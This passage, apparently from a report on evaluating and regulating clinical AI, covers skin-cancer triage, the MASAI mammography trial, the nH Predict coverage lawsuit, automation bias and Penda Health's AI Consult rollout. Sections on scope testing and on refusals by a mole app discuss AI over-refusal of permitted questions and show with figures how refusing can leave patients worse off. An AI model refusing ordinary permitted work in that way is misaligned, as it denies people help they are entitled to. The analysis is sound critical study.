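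The second reader also helped measure errors. When a dermatologist overruled DERM and a biopsy found cancer, the hospital learned about the miss within weeks. Without that review, it learns about a miss only if the patient comes back, perhaps a year later and perhaps to a different hospital. The recorded error rate could therefore fall after the change even if the real one stayed the same. Results from the supervised role can't show how many patients return when a harmless-looking lesion starts to grow, or how long they wait after being told that it was nothing.

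The device class changed as well. DERM had a class IIa mark in the UK, and in 2025 Skin Analytics obtained class III certification in the EU for a version that makes decisions autonomously. Class III is the EU's highest class and requires the closest review of clinical evidence. The UK and EU classes come from different sets of rules, so autonomy isn't the only reason for the difference. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, also recommended DERM in 2025, for three years while the NHS collects more evidence. The evidence gaps it identified include how well DERM works on black and brown skin.

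Assigning a diagnosis is an action by the FDA's definition, so DERM would be fully autonomous for the patients it discharges. A clinician still decides for all other patients. A single position on the grid would therefore describe DERM badly, and assessing the two groups separately would be better.

### How MASAI used AI to decide who reads a mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a smaller step towards autonomy. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers used a commercial system called Transpara to decide which mammograms needed two readers. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the higher-scoring mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

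Earlier software often only marked suspicious areas for radiologists to consider. In the MASAI trial, the software also determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. This changed both its task and its degree of independence. The new hazard was that the software could give a low score to a mammogram with a cancer, and a second radiologist who might have spotted the cancer would never see the image.

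Studies on old mammograms could estimate how often a cancer gets a low score. But they couldn't show how carefully a radiologist would read a mammogram after seeing that the software had given it a 2, or how many cancers would turn up before the next screening. The researchers therefore randomised more than 105,000 women, from April 2021 to December 2022, to screening with AI or to the usual two radiologists without it. Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026:

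| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the dangerous cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would be acceptable if it raised their rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial met its goal, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

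The higher sensitivity with AI could partly reflect overdiagnosis, because the researchers calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. This gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 are probably cancers that the next round of screening would have found anyway, and finding them earlier may help. Some could be overdiagnosed. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because the group without AI should catch up if the extra cancers were only found earlier.

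This is still much stronger evidence than most medical AI has, since it comes from a large randomised trial that measured more than accuracy on stored images. But the trial tested one AI system at four screening sites in one part of Sweden, so the results might not hold with other equipment or less experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram. If a screening programme stopped having radiologists read low-scoring mammograms, it would again increase the AI's independence, and MASAI did not show how many cancers in those mammograms the remaining radiologist had been catching alone.

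### nH Predict and the end of insurance cover

A forecast can also become more dangerous when someone uses it for a different decision. naviHealth, owned by the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealth Group, makes a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with records of earlier patients and forecasts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, including how long they might stay in a nursing home.

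A forecast of 17 days helps the family plan roughly when to have a ramp and a hospital bed ready. If the patient needs 25 days, the family changes its plans. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17 based on that forecast, the patient has to pay for the last eight days, appeal, or go home too early.

This could happen even if the forecasts were as accurate as possible. If 17 days is the median stay for similar patients, about half of them need longer. The model would pass an accuracy test for the planning role, but that wouldn't show that any particular patient was ready to leave on day 17. Using the forecast as a deadline could also make it look more accurate than it is. If insurers end cover on the predicted day, many patients will leave on that day, and their records will appear to confirm the prediction.

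The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage for older people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

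The best-known figure in the lawsuit is an alleged error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed. That is weak evidence about the model. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 wins, and we would still know almost nothing about the other 9,980. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, but many of them may be too ill to do so.

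Some evidence comes from outside the lawsuit. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, the employees who were meant to review the forecasts had little freedom to disagree with them. In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process during that time, but this doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

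In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. The contract claim relies on plan documents telling members that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did what the families allege. The case then moved to discovery, in which the families can demand documents about how the company used the tool.

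If the allegations are true, the task changed from planning a discharge to deciding when to stop paying, and the user changed from care staff to an insurer. Neither risk grid covers this change well, because software for insurance decisions may not count as a medical device. Medicare's rules address it more directly. In February 2024 the agency that runs the programme told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end the patient's care based on that prediction alone.

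## Choosing safeguards that fit the purpose

Medicare's rule against ending care on a prediction alone is a safeguard, but it does little if managers expect reviewers to follow the predictions. Safeguards can fail in practice, so a team has to choose each one for a particular purpose and then test it.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, tells makers to consider three kinds of risk control in this order:

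1. Design the device so that the hazard can't arise, or is less likely to.
2. Add protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic stop.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

For an app that helps people with diabetes, the first kind of control might be to show blood sugar trends but never suggest a dose. The second might be to hold back any unusually large dose until a nurse approves it. The third might be a line in the instructions telling pregnant women not to use the app. The standard also requires makers to check that each control works and hasn't created a new risk.

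Warnings come last because they leave the hazard in place and rely on someone to avoid it every time. Suppose 60% of users read a warning, half of those remember it when it matters, and 80% of those who remember it follow it. The warning then protects 24% of users, whereas a dose limit in the software protects everyone whose dose exceeds it.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, because many alerts flag drug combinations that the doctor chose on purpose. But a doctor who has dismissed 19 useless alerts in a day may well dismiss the next one without reading it.

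Human review is a protective measure, the second kind, if the software can't send a prescription until a doctor signs it, although a signature doesn't prove that the doctor read the prescription. Review is only information, the third kind, if the manual tells doctors to check every prescription but the software doesn't require it.

### A skin-lesion tool with three purposes

Suppose a company has one model that estimates the chance that a mole is a melanoma. It could sell the model as a tool to help dermatologists decide whether to remove a mole, as one to help general practitioners (GPs) decide whom to refer, or as a home app.

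| Purpose | Hazard | Safeguard | Test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to dermatologists | A wrong low score persuades a dermatologist to leave a melanoma | The software hides the score until the dermatologist records a decision | Dermatologists assess stored cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, with and without the delay |
| Aid to dermatologists | High scores lead to more needless removals | The company sets the threshold to limit needless removals | A trial compares removals per melanoma with and without the tool |
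| Aid to dermatologists | The mole is on a part of the body missing from the training images, such as under a nail | The dermatologist enters the body site, and the software gives no score for untested sites | Testers submit 300 cases from untested sites and count the scores |
| Referral tool for GPs | A GP treats a low score as an all-clear | The tool shows only reasons to refer, never "harmless" | GPs assess melanomas with low scores, with and without the tool |
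| Referral tool for GPs | A poor photo produces a wrong score | The software rejects poor photos and asks for another | Practice staff and a specialist photograph the same moles, and researchers compare the scores |
| Referral tool for GPs | False positives fill the dermatology clinic | A dermatologist looks at the photos before offering an appointment | The clinic measures waiting times and how many melanomas the dermatologist turns away |
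| Home app | Someone with a melanoma feels reassured and doesn't see a doctor | The app sends anyone with a bleeding or changing mole to a doctor, whatever the score | Researchers follow users for a year, including those without a flag |
| Home app | Someone gets a frightening result and has nobody to ask | Every flag comes with a booked call from a nurse | The company counts how many flagged users speak to a nurse within two days |
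| Home app | The user photographs the wrong mole | The app asks for photos of the whole area first | A dermatologist examines users' skin after they have used the app |

Some of these safeguards would be useless for another purpose. Hiding the score until the user has recorded a decision may help a dermatologist, but most people checking a mole at home have no opinion to record.

A safeguard can also conflict with the design goal. If the GP tool never labels a mole harmless, it can't do much to reduce referrals. This is acceptable if the goal is to miss fewer melanomas, but a company that promised the health service shorter queues would have to accept the risk of false reassurance and control it in another way. Even without that label, GPs might treat the absence of a reason to refer as an all-clear, as some doctors seem to have done with the stroke alerts. The test therefore has to measure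 what GPs do as well as what the screen shows.

A company can test the limit on body sites in an afternoon with 300 images of excluded sites. If the software scores none of them, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after no failures in n attempts is about 3/n. Following home users for a year is far more expensive, so a company might be tempted to test only the cheap safeguards, even though a wrong all-clear at home could do much more harm than a score for a toenail that a dermatologist is already examining.

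### Does human review catch wrong advice?

Human review is probably the most common safeguard in clinical AI. It is hard to evaluate in ordinary use because a good system makes few errors and nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore test it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unchanged, while the other got recommendations with errors inserted by the researchers in three of the six cases.

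Doctors who got unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who got some wrong ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over six cases, and both groups got good advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient can ask more questions and order tests. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI weren't enough to protect these doctors.

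The effect was smaller in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but there was an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases where an expert abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

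The effect may have been smaller because the pathologists had already made their own estimates. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, and estimating a percentage of cells is not much like making a diagnosis.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when people use a system every day. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) addresses this question. In the AI Airlock, the regulator works with companies to try out rules on real products, and the second phase covered seven. The MHRA concluded that makers shouldn't treat human oversight as a fixed control, because users may check less carefully as they get used to an accurate system.

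One of the seven was TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes. Its precision in real use was 0.989, which would mean that about one item in 90 was wrong. A clinician could therefore check notes for days without finding an important error, but nobody measured whether checking declined.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It is also only indirect evidence about human review of AI. But if the drop reflects a loss of skill, human review is a weaker safeguard, because a reviewer who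 can no longer do the task alone can't reliably catch the software's mistakes.

### What makes reviewers better?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, even though some of the images highlighted areas unrelated to pneumonia.

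Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

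Asking people to decide before they see the output seems more promising, and I expect it would be easy to add to most software.

 

The evidence so far is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the method did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. It therefore suits a purpose in which following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

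A hospital can also measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. If it mixes 50 wrong results into a set of old cases and its dermatologists catch 30, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Repeating the test every six months would show whether the rate is falling. Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so their catch rate in routine work is probably lower.

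Between tests, the hospital could track how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. Participants in the MHRA programme suggested both measures as indirect signs of attention, but neither is conclusive. A doctor who approves a note in four seconds probably hasn't read it, but one who takes four minutes may have been interrupted.

Reviewers should be judged against current practice rather than perfection, since clinicians in the programme acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes either. The comparison should include how serious the errors are, because a wrongly recorded allergy matters more than a misspelt street name.

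### How the FDA might match evidence to risk

In the discussion paper that contains its two-axis grid, the FDA also proposes a way to test generative AI devices. Makers of older software could test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but according to Eglovitch, the FDA thinks the possible range for a chatbot may be too large for that. So it is considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify, with an exam, then supervised work, then periodic checks.

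The exam is "benchmarking", which means running standard tests on the finished device. WSGR, a law firm, explains why testing the foundation model alone isn't enough: the instructions, the sources the device looks things up in, its guardrails and its user interface can all change how it performs. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover:

- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope, and expressing the right amount of uncertainty.
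- Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
- Two concern whether performance holds up when the wording changes or the patients come from different groups.
- One applies only to devices that carry out several steps by themselves, and includes stopping for a human check before an irreversible action.

A device can fail the test for scope by refusing too much as well as too little. An insulin app that won't answer any question containing the word "dose" would stay within its scope but be of little use to someone with diabetes.

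A public benchmark may have been in a foundation model's training data, and a benchmark that every device passes can't distinguish good devices from bad ones. The FDA is asking whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets. These would still test the model alone, though, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with its help.

The second stage, "clinical confirmation", is meant to catch such problems. The FDA describes five forms. Applied to the GP referral tool, they might look like this:

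| Form | For the GP tool | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool scores stored photos of moles with known diagnoses | Whether GPs take equally good photos |
| Shadow deployment | The tool scores new patients' moles, but GPs can't see the scores | How GPs respond to a score |
| Standardised patient interactions | GPs use the tool with trained actors | How accurate it is on real disease |
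| Clinician adjudication | Dermatologists judge the tool's advice in real cases | Errors that the dermatologists would also make |
| Prospective study | GPs use the tool, and researchers follow the patients | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Innolitics says these increase in rigour and in how much they expose patients to the device. The order is only approximate, because adjudication is a way of grading answers and a team could easily combine it with a shadow deployment.

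The FDA would require more evidence for riskier uses, and not every device would need a prospective study. Covington noted that the details are still open. On one reasonable reading, the aid to dermatologists could rely on stored cases, a shadow deployment and an experiment with wrong scores, while the home app would need a prospective study because its main hazard is what people do after an all-clear.

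The FDA also raises the possibility of evaluating the clinician and the AI as a team, and of comparing a device with the care patients would get without it. Both ideas seem right. The experiments on wrong advice show that a team's accuracy can't be worked out from the software's accuracy. And a GP tool that is worse than a dermatologist might still help patients who would otherwise wait four months to see one.

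Critics have focused on the details. Lenz argues that the two stages are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also thinks the FDA has skipped the more basic question of how makers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks, along with examples of when a shadow deployment provides enough evidence.

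Whatever the FDA decides, most devices now on the market have much less evidence than this. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports on an analysis of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 (2.5%) had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks.

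The other devices aren't necessarily unsafe, and software that measures the size of a heart chamber, for example, may not need a trial that counts deaths. Even so, 3 in 1,357 is very low, and a hospital that buys an authorised device shouldn't assume that anyone has shown it to help patients.

### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

The FDA is asking whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, meaning changes over time in the data or the device's performance.

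Innolitics, a consultancy, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release can bankrupt a small company and tests only one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and that monitoring after release covers the version people use and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics therefore wants the FDA to move much of the burden of evidence to after release, which would also benefit the companies that buy its services.

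Existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps in the earlier evidence, but Lenz doubts that the agency will allow this in practice. In her experience, it has been reluctant to do so. The MHRA takes a middle position, in which monitoring complements strong evidence from before release and makers plan both together.

Whether the trade is good depends largely on how quickly errors are discovered. Suppose the home app gets 50,000 new users a month, of whom 50 have a melanoma. The company believes the app's sensitivity is 90%, but it is really 70%, so the app misses 15 melanomas a month instead of five. If the missed melanomas take a year to show up, the app will by then have missed 120 more than the company expected. If the app instead produced too many false positives, the company could see that in the first week's flags.

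Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence when errors are quick to find, the harm is reversible, and someone can switch the device off. The home app doesn't meet these conditions, but the GP tool might if a dermatologist reviewed a random sample of the moles it didn't flag.

The trade also requires someone to do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. According to MedTech Dive, an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments, in which patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted makers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that companies argued existing duties, such as handling complaints and correcting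 faulty products, were enough.

Complaints are a poor way to find missed melanomas because the patients don't know about them. Some companies argue for less evidence before release, and some, not necessarily the same ones, argue against new monitoring duties. If the FDA accepted both arguments, there would be less evidence both before and after release. A regulator should accept less evidence before release only if it can enforce monitoring afterwards.

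### How to notice use beyond purpose

A device can perform exactly as it did in testing while people use it for a different purpose. Makers have four main ways to prevent or detect such use.

Input limits stop the software from accepting cases it wasn't made for. The GP tool could require the patient's age and reject cases involving children. This works only if the age entered is true, and a GP in a hurry may type "18" for a younger patient to get past the check.

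Output limits restrict the kinds of answer the software produces. In the MHRA programme, TORTUS was supposed to document consultations without influencing diagnosis. Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes showed signs of possible content outside that purpose. With guardrails, the figure was much lower but still 20%.

The programme also shows why safeguards need realistic tests. One TORTUS guardrail was meant to stop people from manipulating the system with hostile instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope content in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system. A second safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both settings.

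Usage logs can show a change in use that is not visible in any single case. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical measures that compare the data a model receives now with data from an earlier period. If 2% of patients in the GP tool's study were under 25 but 15% of its current patients are, someone may be using it to screen students. The company should find out why the share has risen before deciding whether this is a problem.

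A change in equipment can shift the data even when users behave as before. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI model had not changed. Logs should therefore record the equipment and its software version as well as the patients.

Logs are less useful when the misuse happens away from the screen. A stroke alert system can't record that a doctor ruled out a stroke because there was no alert. The hospital could look for this by checking how often doctors sent patients home before a radiologist had read the scan.

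Reports from outside the company can fill some of the gaps. Participants in the MHRA workshop on intended purpose suggested that makers read customer reviews, and that clinicians outside the company act as "smoke detectors", since patients may not know what a product is for. For example, if an app is only meant to help people prepare for a doctor's visit, a user who writes in a five-star review that it "saved me a trip to the doctor" may have used it instead of going.

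Makers also need to review the product as a whole from time to time. Separate updates could give Numan's health coach a memory, access to blood results and advice for particular conditions. Each might seem harmless, but workshop participants thought that together they made the product look like a medical device. The company has to notice such a change before it can ask whether the law requires new approval.

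### When strict limits send people to a chatbot

A limit on what an app will do protects people only if the alternative they turn to is safer. The workshop participants recognised that someone refused by a regulated app can ask a general chatbot, which may answer anything.

Suppose the home app refuses to assess 1,000 people because their moles are on parts of the body it wasn't tested on, and ten of them have a melanoma. If the app had given them a result anyway, it would have sent six of the ten to a doctor. Suppose also that half of the people it refuses go straight to a doctor, and the rest ask a chatbot, which sends 40% of those with a melanoma to a doctor. Seven of the ten then reach a doctor, so refusing helps a little. But if only a fifth go straight to a doctor, about five of the ten reach one, and refusing does harm.

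The workshop participants wanted general chatbots to stop giving medical advice. That would be very hard to enforce, since people can run some models on their own computers, and it would take away useful information from people who can't easily see a doctor.

A more practical option for the app's maker is to change what happens after a refusal. If the app only displays "We can't assess this mole", the user has to work out the next step. More users will probably see a doctor if the app explains that it can't assess moles under a nail, offers to book an appointment and saves the photo for the visit. The company can test this by counting how many do.

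## Trying the design with clinicians before full release

A system can fail in a busy clinic even if every safeguard passes its own test, for example because its advice arrives after the patient has left. A team can find many such problems before full release by trying the design in usability sessions, then simulated cases, a shadow deployment and a limited pilot. Only the pilot exposes patients to some risk, so the team should find as many problems as it can before then.

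### What each step can reveal

In a usability session, a clinician uses a prototype for a realistic task while a designer watches. The model doesn't have to exist yet, because the designer can write its output by hand. A few sessions can reveal that people misread a score or overlook a warning. They can't show how accurate the model will be, or how the same clinician will use it at the end of a night shift.

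Simulated cases let a team see how clinicians handle rare emergencies and wrong advice without endangering anyone, as in the experiments on automation bias. But these cases are often tidier than real ones. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians guessed whether cases were real or synthetic and recognised 86% of the synthetic ones. In the synthetic conversations, people took turns perfectly and answered every question directly. Software that handles such conversations may still struggle when a tired mother and two children all talk at once.

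A shadow deployment tests the system on real patients as they arrive, without showing its output to the people treating them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to check at this stage, including missing data, response times, results for different groups of patients, and how often the system is used on patients it wasn't built for. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a shadow deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months, a model predicted how long each child with a heart condition would stay, and the researchers compared 1,052 predictions with the actual stays, month by month. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team used a shadow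 deployment of chest X-ray software to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

A shadow deployment can't show how clinicians will respond to the output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on how to run one and that methods vary a lot. A maker's claim that its product "passed" a shadow deployment therefore means little unless the maker also states how many patients the deployment covered and what result would have counted as a failure.

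In a limited pilot, a few clinicians see the system's output and can act on it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting a pilot only after the system has met the criteria for the earlier steps. It also recommends that the pilot include human approval of the system's actions, limited permissions for the system and a tested fallback.

Before the pilot starts, the team should write down its criteria for stopping, because people who have spent two years on a product can easily find reasons to continue. A single event should be enough to meet some of these criteria. For example, the team might pause the pilot if an urgent alert fails to appear on a clinician's screen, or if wrong advice leads to serious harm.

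Other criteria should be based on rates. Suppose a team will tolerate harmful advice in 2% of cases, and independent doctors review 200 outputs. If the team pauses the pilot when the doctors find nine or more harmful outputs, a system with a true rate of 2% has about a 2% chance of being paused, but a system with a true rate of 5% has about a one in three chance of continuing. Pausing at seven would reduce that chance to about one in eight, but would raise the chance of pausing the 2% system to about one in nine. Seven seems better if a pause delays the pilot by only a week or two. Neither rule would detect a harm that happens once in 5,000 visits.

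### How Penda Health built AI Consult

AI Consult checks primary-care visits as they happen. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it with its electronic records supplier, and OpenAI provided the language model and technical advice. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed.

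In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback on a visit. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the feedback from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of these, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and one had too few notes to judge. The team found no harmful advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an outside panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these affected the clinician's final notes. Penda's audit had found none in 99 cases. If the true rate there had also been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the difference is probably not luck.

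The two groups may have had different standards. One doctor gave ten of the 37 most serious verdicts, and a later check found many of the 37 debatable. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. Still, a team shouldn't start a pilot based only on an audit by its own staff.

The second version, finished in January 2025, checks every visit automatically, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

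Penda made several attempts at choosing when to run the check. It first tried running it when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. If the check ran too early, the feedback wasn't useful. Penda eventually ran it whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another.

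This caused a new problem in testing. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while a clinician was typing notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the half-written notes and could produce another red alert about whatever was missing. Engineers broke this cycle by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered the check.

Red alerts were still too frequent because the model's standard for a complete medical history was higher than what Penda's clinicians normally record. The extra questions about history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much. Penda therefore added examples of red, yellow and green cases to the model's instructions. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, but the threshold for gaps in the history was more lenient.

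Testing also changed the display. An early design showed only red pop-ups, which left no way to offer less urgent advice, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

### What changed in the first month of use

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and treated the first month as an induction period. Clinicians reported in surveys and online discussions that the model's output called for tests their clinics didn't have and patient history they didn't routinely collect. Penda changed the instructions to fit local practice.

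Staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the advice often arrived too late. The system had slowed because so many clinicians were now using it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A shadow deployment in all the clinics would probably have revealed this problem before anyone depended on the advice.

A bigger problem was that clinicians often didn't act on red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that still had a red result at the final check. It also measured this in a comparison group, where the software ran in shadow mode and clinicians never saw the alerts. At first, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so it concentrated on persuading clinicians to use them. It appointed a colleague in each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how they ranked. The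 share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

This measure could mislead because a clinician might clear a red alert by typing in the missing detail without examining the patient again, so Penda also needed other people to judge the quality of care.

### The first study

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less common errors were with AI Consult:

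| Kind of error | Induction month | Main period | 95% confidence interval for main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

For treatment, this means one fewer visit with an error in every 14. The figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of the errors remained.

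However, the doctors judged only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may come from recording things they would have done anyway. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters when patients are waiting. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse it.

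About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but two patients died. One was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician had the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but early in the induction period, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A team should therefore confirm that urgent alerts appear on every screen before a pilot's first patient arrives.

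The other was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group. The software produced red alerts about this patient too, but in shadow mode nobody could see them. A team planning a shadow deployment has to decide in advance whether someone will look at the most urgent outputs and intervene. Intervening makes the comparison less clean, since some patients in the comparison group would then benefit from the software. But if the team already has good reason to trust the urgent alerts, hiding all of them is hard to justify.

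### A later trial that measured patient outcomes

A second test, with much more complete follow-up of patients, ran from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, a missed diagnosis and death.

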